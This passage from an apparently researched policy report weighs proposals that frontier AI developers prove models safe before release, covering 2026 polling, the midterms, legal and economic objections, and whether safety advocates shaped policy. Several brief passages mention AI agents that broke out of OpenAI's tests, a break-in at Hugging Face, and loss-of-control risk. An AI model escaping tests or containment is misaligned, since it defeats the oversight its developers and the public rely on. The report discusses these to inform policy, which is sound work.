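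Slower progress is a vague drawback to most people, while a delay to new medicines is more specific. The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to testing whether people would accept such a delay. Before giving their views on development, respondents rated possible benefits, and 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to build AI that performs as well as human experts. But 57% still thought that such AI should never be built or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Respondents did not have to say how long a delay they would accept.

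The drawback American officials mention most is losing ground to China. In a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll on this question, included in Public Citizen's list, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording strongly favored the careful option. Its description included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose safety and protection from America's enemies in one answer.

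The institute's 2026 survey included a harder question, on shared international safety standards. Opponents' arguments included the warning that China might continue "developing AI without restrictions" while the United States accepted limits. The standards were supported by 55% and opposed by 26%, less support than on any of the eight questions about federal oversight. Among Republicans, 49% were in favor and 33% opposed. Some of them may have disliked international agreements in general, but the mention of China probably mattered too. In another question, 71% chose keeping AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, rather than giving developers the freedom to innovate.

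Americans want AI to be safe and want their country to stay ahead, but pollsters have mostly not asked them to choose between the two. Pollsters could ask whether the government should hold back an American model whose safety is uncertain if a Chinese company is about to release one just as powerful. Support for holding it back would presumably be lower than 87%, but existing polls don't show whether it would still be a majority.

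### The 2026 elections

Supporting a policy in a poll is different from voting for it. In a January 2024 poll on Public Citizen's list, 76% of voters said they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI. The congressional elections of November 3, 2026, were a chance to see whether voters would act on that preference.

Very few voters named AI as their reason for voting. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last among the issues in his survey, at 1%. A headline in *Tech Insider* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, puts the share who "cite AI in vote" at 56%. Both figures could be right if one pollster asked for the single most important issue and the other asked whether AI played any part. The 1% figure better indicates what decided votes, although voters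 who cared about jobs or electricity bills might have had AI in mind.

AI mattered more in places where data centers were planned. According to Mills, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their communities. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this opposition helped shape key races, and that well-funded groups backing faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

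A vote against a data center is weak evidence of support for proof of safety, since people may object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% preferred banning new data centers in their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred a ban when the alternative included guardrails for the AI systems inside. Those guardrails would not reduce noise, so the drop suggests that some opponents were also concerned about AI itself. But the guardrails combined safety requirements with retraining and other protections for workers, so the survey cannot show which of these reduced support for a ban.

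Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same event that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. That kind of anger could help a politician who promises tougher rules, but it gives no more support to an approval rule than to a testing rule. A member of Congress who voted against either one would probably have lost few votes in 2026 for that reason alone.

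## What are the main arguments against the requirement, and how are they answered?

Most critics of an approval rule accept that frontier models can be dangerous. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the worries about AI-assisted hacking legitimate but thinks government approval would be the wrong response. The critics object to the delay, the officials who would decide, and how much the rule would miss. Several of these objections apply equally to a power to block models, while others apply only to a rule that makes a model wait when its safety is in doubt.

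### Why put the burden on developers?

Developers hold most of the evidence, so a government that had to prove a model dangerous would depend on the company it was trying to stop. According to Hatheway, private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, agrees that companies know their own models best but sees this as a reason against the requirement. His example is Anthropic, which found the danger in Mythos Preview through its own tests and restricted access to the model without being ordered to. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects reputation, profit and lawsuits to keep companies careful. Hatheway replies that safety would then depend on which chief executive was in charge. The Mythos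 example supports her as much as him, since a less careful company might not have done the same.

Some harms are also impossible to reverse or compensate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in a Politico article that the advocacy group Encode reposted, describes the American approach to computing as one that responds after harm occurs. This works when the harm is limited and the company can pay for it. But a lawsuit cannot bring back the victims of a pandemic, and the damages could exceed the company's assets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and argues that a similar response might come too late if an AI system had already escaped human control.

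Finally, makers of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors already have to prove that their products are safe. Lyons answers that a drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are bounded, whereas a language model can meet an almost endless range of requests. He concludes that a safety certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after approval, and developers may be unable to show that their best models are safe. But it doesn't justify presuming safety, because if even the developer cannot list what might go wrong, outsiders will find it harder to prove that something will.

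### The legal argument from precaution

Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to act. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply this principle to the possibility that AI causes human extinction. They claim the principle has become a general principle of international law. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life. Together, these would require states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

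Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. If the principle's legal status is weaker than they think, the duty is weaker too. Even a firm duty to regulate would not settle which rule a government must adopt, so a state could argue that compulsory testing and a power to block releases were enough precaution.

The principle is also of little use when both choices could do irreversible harm. Patients could die while a model that would have helped them is under review, and people could die in an attack if a dangerous model is released. Governments therefore still have to compare the two risks.

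### How much does delay cost?

The usual evidence that delay does harm comes from medicine. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance cites two scholars who wrote that fearful regulators demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves. Regulators do have this incentive, because people blame an official for approving a harmful drug but seldom notice the patients who never received a good one.

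Marchand's figures are less convincing. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, while the number of experimental drugs in testing rose from about 11,000 a year before the COVID pandemic to more than 14,000. But drugs take years to complete trials, so many of the additional ones could not have reached a final decision yet. He also cites a melanoma treatment the FDA rejected, which a *Wall Street Journal* columnist says could save 2,500 lives a year, but a fair count would also include the lives saved by rejecting bad drugs.

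Castro adds that safety reviews of new aircraft take the FAA five to nine years. Developers often replace their models within months, so on that timetable an approval rule would effectively be a ban. AI reviews have been much shorter so far. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks, though it looked only at biological risks and did not try to prove the model was safe. Customers also keep the previous model during a review, so they lose only what the new one would have added in that time.

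That loss can still be large, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth accepting. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe, *C* the cost of the catastrophe and *B* the benefit lost by waiting. Assume for now that waiting removes the danger, because the developer uses the time to fix it. Holding the model back is then right when

*p* × *C* > *B*, or *p* > *B*/*C*.

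Suppose the harm from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times *B*, the benefit lost by waiting, and the evidence puts *p*, the probability that release causes the catastrophe, somewhere between 0.01% and 1%. The company should release the model if *p* is below 0.1% and wait if it is above. At 0.01%, the expected loss from release is 0.0001 × 1,000*B*, or a tenth of *B*, so the company should go ahead. At 1%, the expected loss is ten times *B*, so it should wait.

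Because the 0.1% threshold falls inside the range, the same model with the same tests may be released or held back depending on who has the burden of proof. If a government has to show that *p* is above 0.1%, it will fail, and the company may release the model. If the developer has to show that *p* is below 0.1%, it will also fail, and the model can't be released yet.

The answer changes with the cost of delay:

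| Benefit lost by waiting | Cost of the catastrophe, as a multiple of that benefit | Dividing line | If *p* is between 0.01% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 10,000 | 0.01% | Hold the model back, whoever has the burden |
| As in the example | 1,000 | 0.1% | The burden of proof decides |
| Three times as large | About 333 | 0.3% | The burden of proof decides |
| Ten times as large | 100 | 1% | Release, whoever has the burden |

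People can disagree about a long review because they expect different benefits from AI (*B*). Someone who thinks AI is about to cure major diseases may oppose the review and still take catastrophe seriously, while someone who expects only a slightly better chatbot may support it without being hostile to technology.

A regulator could also use the average value of *p* instead of relying on the burden of proof. If *p* is equally likely to lie below or above 0.1%, and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, its average is about 0.2%. This is twice the dividing line, so the regulator should delay the model's release. The high values dominate the average because they involve much larger expected losses. But a critic who considers the high values far-fetched will get a lower average, and no test result would settle which of them is right.

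In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei calls for stricter testing of AI but faster approval of the medicines it helps to discover. He writes that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he worries that a large number of new ones will overwhelm it. The two demands are compatible, but if a cure depends on a new model, holding back the model also delays the cure.

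### Could officials punish companies they dislike?

Castro argues that once a company needs permission, technical decisions inevitably become political. He asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It says these might begin with reasonable safety measures and end with demands about what a model may say, as in China.

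Probably the most serious objection to an approval rule is that an official who dislikes a company could harm it just by being slow. If the government instead had the power to block a release, the official would at least have to act and, under a good law, defend the decision.

But rejecting an approval rule does not remove the danger, since the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in June without one. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) opposes an "FDA for AI" but still considers the informal system worse in some ways. A formal regulator would have to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within powers defined by Congress. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

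Unlike Londoño, Mowshowitz supports a formal approval process for the largest models of the leading labs, with procedures that officials would find hard to abuse. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, he feared that the White House would improvise instead. Both want rules to replace discretion, but they disagree about whether a statute would restrain officials or just give them another power to misuse.

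Limiting the risks a regulator may consider would help prevent officials from rejecting models for political reasons. Amodei's June proposal covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An official could not lawfully use it to reject a model for being politically biased. An official acting in bad faith might still exaggerate a cyber risk, so the company would also need a way to challenge the finding.

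### Do the companies want rules that suit themselves?

A large company can afford to comply with a safety rule more easily than a start-up can. Lyons writes that this is why economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. He accepts that Altman's concern was sincere, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who observed that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". David Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's November plan.

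The charge is stronger when rivals cannot see the rules. Only participating companies, such as OpenAI and Nvidia, know the details of the White House's unpublished review framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Start-ups outside that group therefore cannot prepare to meet its standard.

Supporters usually answer by proposing thresholds that exempt smaller developers. According to Quartz, Anthropic's June proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from developers with at least $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Most start-ups would be exempt. This answers the objection about small companies fairly well, but not the one about open-weight developers, because some of them are large.

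A rule that looks neutral can still make open-weight release impossible. If every developer had to monitor users and be able to withdraw its model, companies that sell access through their own servers could comply, but those that publish their models' parameters could not. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to forbid everything that makes them good.

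A company's motives for supporting the requirement are hard to establish and matter less than the rule itself. An irreversible release may deserve a higher standard of evidence even if that benefits a competitor. The companies have also lobbied for weaker rules. Altman told senators in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous, and in 2024 Anthropic opposed enforcement before harm occurs. More useful questions are who sets the thresholds, whether outsiders can read them, and whether an open-weight developer could realistically pass.

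### China, open models and internal use

The United States cannot make developers in China wait for approval, so Castro expects American companies to bear the costs of approval while foreign ones keep releasing models that anyone can download. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that because Chinese models are close to the frontier and cheaper, each unpredictable pause in access to American models gives customers a reason to switch. The countries and companies that switch may then adopt Chinese technical standards too.

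This undermines the cost example's assumption that waiting removes the danger. If a Chinese company will soon publish an equally capable model, holding back the American one might remove only a tenth of the risk. The dividing line would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, and release would be the better choice across the whole range of evidence. If the Chinese model is a year away, the delay may remove much more of the risk, because defenders can use that year. Castro himself wants the country to repair its insecure software instead of suppressing AI, and repairs take time. The choice therefore depends heavily on how far behind the next developer is, which may differ between hacking and biology.

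Part of the commercial complaint is that reviews could take customers by surprise. A published timetable would let them plan, although it would not make American models cheaper. An American rule could also cover foreign companies that sell access in the United States, but it could do little about parameters that are already online. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

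Helen Toner, interim executive director of the research center CSET, argues in the article that Encode reposted that many of the most worrying risks come from what companies do with their models internally. A rule on release would not address those risks, she says, and could make matters worse because companies would have advanced models for longer before the public and independent experts could examine them.

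Toner's first point is a reason to add another rule while keeping this one. OpenAI's June blueprint, for example, calls for certified outside assessors to examine highly capable models in internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as companies, rather than individual models or their uses. This would cover a model that never reaches customers. Toner's second point is harder to answer. If an approval rule gave outsiders no access to a model during the wait, only the developer would learn from it. She prefers to involve regulators early as advisers, without giving them a veto.

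### Would the US Constitution allow it?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring people to get permission before speaking. Castro argues that AI models are closer to publishing than to medicines. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that what a language model writes is speech, not conduct.

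The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and the State Department refused to let him share the program or his paper about it. According to Lawfare, he sued and won in a district court, which treated his human-readable source code as speech. Mark and Scher add that the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine, and that the case ended before the Supreme Court could hear it.

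Some argue by analogy that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads as a message. Text that people produce with a model probably counts as their own speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, writers who disagreed about the merits of California's SB 1047 agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak". But SB 1047 did not require the state's permission for a release, so an approval rule could face a stronger challenge.

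If courts did apply the First Amendment, Mark and Scher expect them to treat licensing as an administrative prior restraint. That is lawful if it comes with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval or refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last of these conflicts with the purpose of an approval rule, which is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In the cost example, officials could not show that the chance of catastrophe was above 0.1%, so a judge might order them to approve the model. The approval rule would then work like a power to block in the cases where the difference between the two matters. Congress could try to avoid this by defining the evidence a developer must submit, so that officials would have to prove only that the evidence was missing or inadequate. It is uncertain whether a court would accept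 that.

The government would not need the four safeguards if its rule were content-neutral, meaning it did not depend on what anyone says. A test of whether a model can escape from a closed network might qualify, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen probably would not, because it concerns the content of the answer. If a test did not qualify, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

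Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could survive even this. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, including by training them in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. By the same reasoning, a serious possibility that a model would help terrorists make biological weapons might justify holding the model back. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more skeptical about loss of control, which is more abstract.

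A conditional prohibition would be harder to defend. If the First Amendment covers AI development, a moratorium is close to a classic prior restraint, like the government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. The government would then have to show that development was certain to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

The president probably could not impose an approval rule alone. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the administration lacks the authority to require vetting, and Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a law. Open-weight models may be the hardest to regulate. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to do so.

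### Deadlines, appeals and independent examiners

Several proposals try to keep a check before release while limiting the harm the check could do. A time limit on review answers the objection about delay and makes it harder for officials to punish a company by not reviewing its model. OpenAI's blueprint includes such a deadline. If CAISI met the deadline, the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

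The default outcome when the review period expires matters more than the length of the period. Automatic release, which OpenAI proposes, favors the developer whenever the agency is short of staff, but automatic refusal would give no protection against slow officials. The Brennan Center doubts that even the 30 days in the White House's June order are enough, because testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and the fixes then take time. Congress could allow a single extension if the agency gives a judge specific reasons. The cost example suggests a natural limit on waiting, because *B* rises as the wait grows longer, and so does the evidence needed to justify a further wait.

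Allowing developers to **appeal to a court** would address favoritism and supply one of the constitutional safeguards. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass accountability to the courts. Appeals would have to be quick, because a model would be outdated by the time its developer won a year-long case. Judges would also need to know whether to decide if the model is dangerous or if the developer's evidence of safety is good enough. When a model's safety is uncertain, the evidence can be inadequate even though no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

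**Independent examiners** could reduce the influence of both officials and companies. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government as the examiner. Either way, the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against favoritism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this sharply different from OpenAI's answer, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

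The Cato Institute warns that aggressive audits by private examiners could push developers to restrict lawful speech. It proposes limiting audits to a list of catastrophic harms and requiring content-neutral standards. Examiners may also grow too close to the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether examiners remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Hatheway would instead fund university and nonprofit testers with public and philanthropic money, so that they would not need money from the industry.

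A limited early release reduces the benefit lost by waiting. Toner thinks the government's cyber defense agency should have had early access to Mythos so it could help protect power grids and other infrastructure. If giving a model to such defenders first preserved half the benefit in the cost example, the threshold for withholding it from everyone else would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Early release works best for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. For biological weapons, there may be little that defenders can fix in a few weeks, and a longer wait would sacrifice correspondingly more of the benefit.

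## Did AI safety advocates bring about the change?

Advocates probably made the change possible but did not determine when it came. They developed many of the ideas now in laws and bills and helped persuade governments to set up the bodies that test frontier models. Yet the US government turned away from the subject in 2025 despite their campaigning, and returned to it only after a model proved unusually good at hacking.

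"Advocates" here means the researchers, campaigners and donors who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Scholars have published little on why governments changed their positions in 2026. Their work mostly covers 2023 and 2024, and nearly all accounts of the past year come from journalists or from people who have taken a side in the debate.

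### Five explanations

Advocates tend to think that they laid the groundwork and that events then confirmed their warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews events since the bestselling book of the same name came out a year earlier, including Mythos's hacking ability and the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests. Some critics also think advocates brought about the change, and blame them for it. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in a Stanford student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown.

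Others think officials acted because of national security and would have done so whatever advocates had said. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) attributes the White House's abrupt policy change to the arrival of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A third group points to anger at technology companies. In *'There Is One Fight'*, Koebler (2026) calls the November elections a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) describes a backlash that unites people who agree on little else.

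The AI companies themselves may have wanted rules. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the suspicion that leading developers encourage public fear to get regulation so expensive that no newcomer can compete. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, called the alarm of September 2026 a "psy op" (a campaign of psychological manipulation).

Görgen doubts that the government adopted anything like what advocates asked for. He argues that Hassett's comparison with the FDA no longer held once Trump called off the signing of the May order, since the FDA cannot drop its approval process just to avoid inconveniencing drug companies. On this view, officials used the language of drug approval without shifting the burden of proof.

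### What came before each move

| When | What governments or legislators did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and founded AISI | Open letters, and meetings between Sunak and advocates |
| 2025 | The US and other governments played down AI safety | A new US president took office; advocates kept campaigning |
| May–June 2026 | The White House considered a "proven safe" rule, then signed a voluntary order | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April |
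| July 23, 2026 | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 21 |
| September 3–4, 2026 | Sanders and Casar announced their ban; Onwurah questioned British ministers | The break-in, and an open letter from AI company employees |
| Second week of September 2026 | Dozens of members of Congress called for action | An Anthropic researcher resigned in public |

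The strongest evidence that advocates had influence comes from Britain in 2023. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, policy writer Anton Leicht credits Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates for both the AI Safety Summit and the AI Safety Institute (AISI). No AI model had yet carried out an attack, so officials were responding to arguments and to the sudden progress of chatbots.

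Campaigning alone does not explain the change, because advocates had money and signatures in 2025 and the US government still moved away from AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had received over $600 million for its work, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper arguing that official concern about extinction goes further than the arguments for it justify. More than 50,000 people signed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. Yet Vice President J.D. Vance told that year's summit that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025). The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI, and the institute's parent agency told partner scientists to stop listing "AI safety" among the skills it expected, according to the German Marshall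 Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

Advocates had one clear success that year, when they helped defeat an attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, had just written that the movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight" when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, abandoned a deal on the suspension. In *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published in Transformer, he admitted his mistake but still doubted that the victory was as significant as it looked.

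Government action in 2026 followed incidents more closely than advocacy campaigns. The White House took up pre-release testing within about a month of the Mythos announcement. Two House bills came out two days after the news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, said in his press release that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

The FRONTIER Act's three-tier system of audits would have taken more than two days to design, and Obernolte and Trahan had already circulated a draft in June, before the public knew of any break-in. The incident can explain why the bill appeared on July 23, but not why someone had already worked out what such a law might contain.

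It is harder to tell whether advocates brought about the change in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 7 or 8 (accounts differ), writing that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His announcement was meant to persuade and contained no new test result. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says Coxon's posts received 173 million views and cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggested that AI gained more public prominence in a week than in the previous year. Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI posed risks to national security.

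The posts clearly increased attention, but their effect on legislation is less certain. Before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill and Onwurah had sent her letter. The Senate negotiations were gaining momentum that week but had stalled by the end of the month. Trump rejected a slowdown and called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

### What the measures cover

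The June order fits the national security explanation best, because its benchmark measures only hacking and leaves out the advocates' main fear, losing control of AI. Görgen adds that the leaked May draft contained only one mandatory provision, an instruction to the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Developers could have declined to take part.

However, hacking cannot explain the earlier laws. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, months before Mythos, and the EU published its code of practice the same year. Both cover biological weapons and loss of control, which advocates had been writing about for years. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, is hostile to the AI safety movement but finds that the movement's way of estimating catastrophic harm shaped the safety frameworks that companies publish. It objects that companies designed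 these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. California and New York then required large developers to publish them.

The federal government has since widened its interest beyond hacking. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and asked a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. Michael had called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" a month earlier, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), so officials can evidently take up a concern while attacking the people who raised it.

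Current rules also support Görgen's doubt about the burden of proof. Apart from China's content rules, no measure now in force makes a developer wait to release a system until an authority accepts its evidence. This shows how little governments adopted, but it doesn't explain why they adopted the measures they did.

Public anger is the weakest explanation for the content of frontier AI rules. Voters who were angry about AI in November got local restrictions on data centers. Worries about children led to a lawsuit. Hashim and Irwin report that in October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging harm to young users of ChatGPT and modeling their case on an earlier one against Meta. Neither losing that lawsuit nor abandoning a data center would require a company to prove anything about whether its next model could help make a pathogen.

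### Who wrote the rules and who paid

The May order's supporters in the White House were Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Görgen says they saw Mythos as a national security emergency. None of them is a safety campaigner, although someone told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk, who spoke to Trump before he called off the signing, all had ties to the industry.

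Still, officials might have acted differently if advocates had never existed. Anthropic, whose leaders had long worried about AI risk, found Mythos's abilities in its own tests and chose to announce them. Wiles had met its chief executive some weeks before the dispute over Hassett's remark. CAISI, which tested the safeguards on Fable 5, was the AI Safety Institute under a new name. Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, told Politico that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed. That suggests advocates had failed to persuade this administration, but it then relied partly on the institute they had persuaded the previous administration to build.

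Outside the White House, companies have had more access than campaigners. Leach (2026) found in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that participants in the 2023 and 2024 Senate AI hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology firms spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to a count cited by Quartz, though that total covers lobbying on all issues, not only AI rules. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026.

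But the companies did not all want the same rules. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports binding rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, which opposes most regulation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. An explanation based on company interests therefore has to specify which company wanted which rule.

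Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that companies did not invent the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also found a 62-page record of Dario Amodei debating the risk in 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a company that sincerely fears AI can still prefer rules that suit it. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would require a judge's approval before the Commerce Department could repeat what it did to Fable 5.

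Wang's evidence of coordination is mostly shared funding and acquaintances. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, openly gave organizational support to the July letter from AI company employees, and Wang traces both to effective altruist donors or organizations. This shows that advocates organized the letter, but the more than 1,000 employees who signed it may still have been sincere, since they were asking for something that could slow down their own employers. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so such rankings usually reflect money from employees and company committees, and they cannot show what effect the money had.

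Johnston makes the opposite accusation. He collected over 10,000 posts on X and found that accounts with ties to the industry, its political groups and the White House did much to spread the attacks on advocates after Coxon resigned. But he found the accounts by searching for those attacks, so his data cannot show how many critics of AI safety have such ties. He also concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded. Both sides run campaigns, but neither Johnston nor Wang measures whether these changed any legislator's position.

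Election spending is a slightly better test. Gage counts $72.3 million from super PACs focused on AI. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Of this, $44.4 million came from groups usually labeled "pro-safety". Gage divides these into safety groups, which fear the technology, and populists, who object mainly to the people who control it. Public First's network backed candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the candidates' party probably mattered much more than the money.

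One New York primary suggests the same. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who was behind the state's original AI safety bill. Bores lost, which the industry lobbyist Adam Kovacevich called embarrassing for supporters of regulation. But the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Observers disagree about how much AI influenced the election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local contests. According to Gage, the figure of 56% of voters who cited AI comes from an NBC exit poll that combined AI with data centers. The election cannot explain what governments did before it, but it may matter more for 2027.

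### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. Advocates could have prepared the ideas, a hacking scare could have led officials to use some of them, companies could have bargained over the details, and public anger could have made it safer for politicians to join in. Görgen's argument is compatible with all of these because it concerns how far the change went.

Whether the White House would have acted without the advocates is disputed. The drafts of the May order, and the names of their editors, would help settle the question. Advocates had more influence than the final text suggests if early drafts mentioned loss of control or safety cases and officials later cut those passages, and less if every draft dealt only with hacking. The unpublished review framework would show whether officials have since added tests for other dangers.

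It is also unclear whether companies led politicians toward regulation or followed them. For SB 1047, anyone can compare Anthropic's letter with the later amendments. A similar comparison for Congress would need the company's confidential draft bill, the Senate negotiators' unpublished text and the dates of both. Lobbying reports give totals and name bills, but do not record the specific wording lobbyists asked for. Messages between Coxon and campaign groups from before his resignation could show whether anyone planned the publicity.

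### Tests first or a ban first?

Advocates disagree about what to ask for, partly because they explain their past successes differently. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the movement's influence to quantitative tests and to practical proposals that fit existing rules. That explanation favors asking for disclosure and testing first, then for stricter rules once officials know how to administer them.

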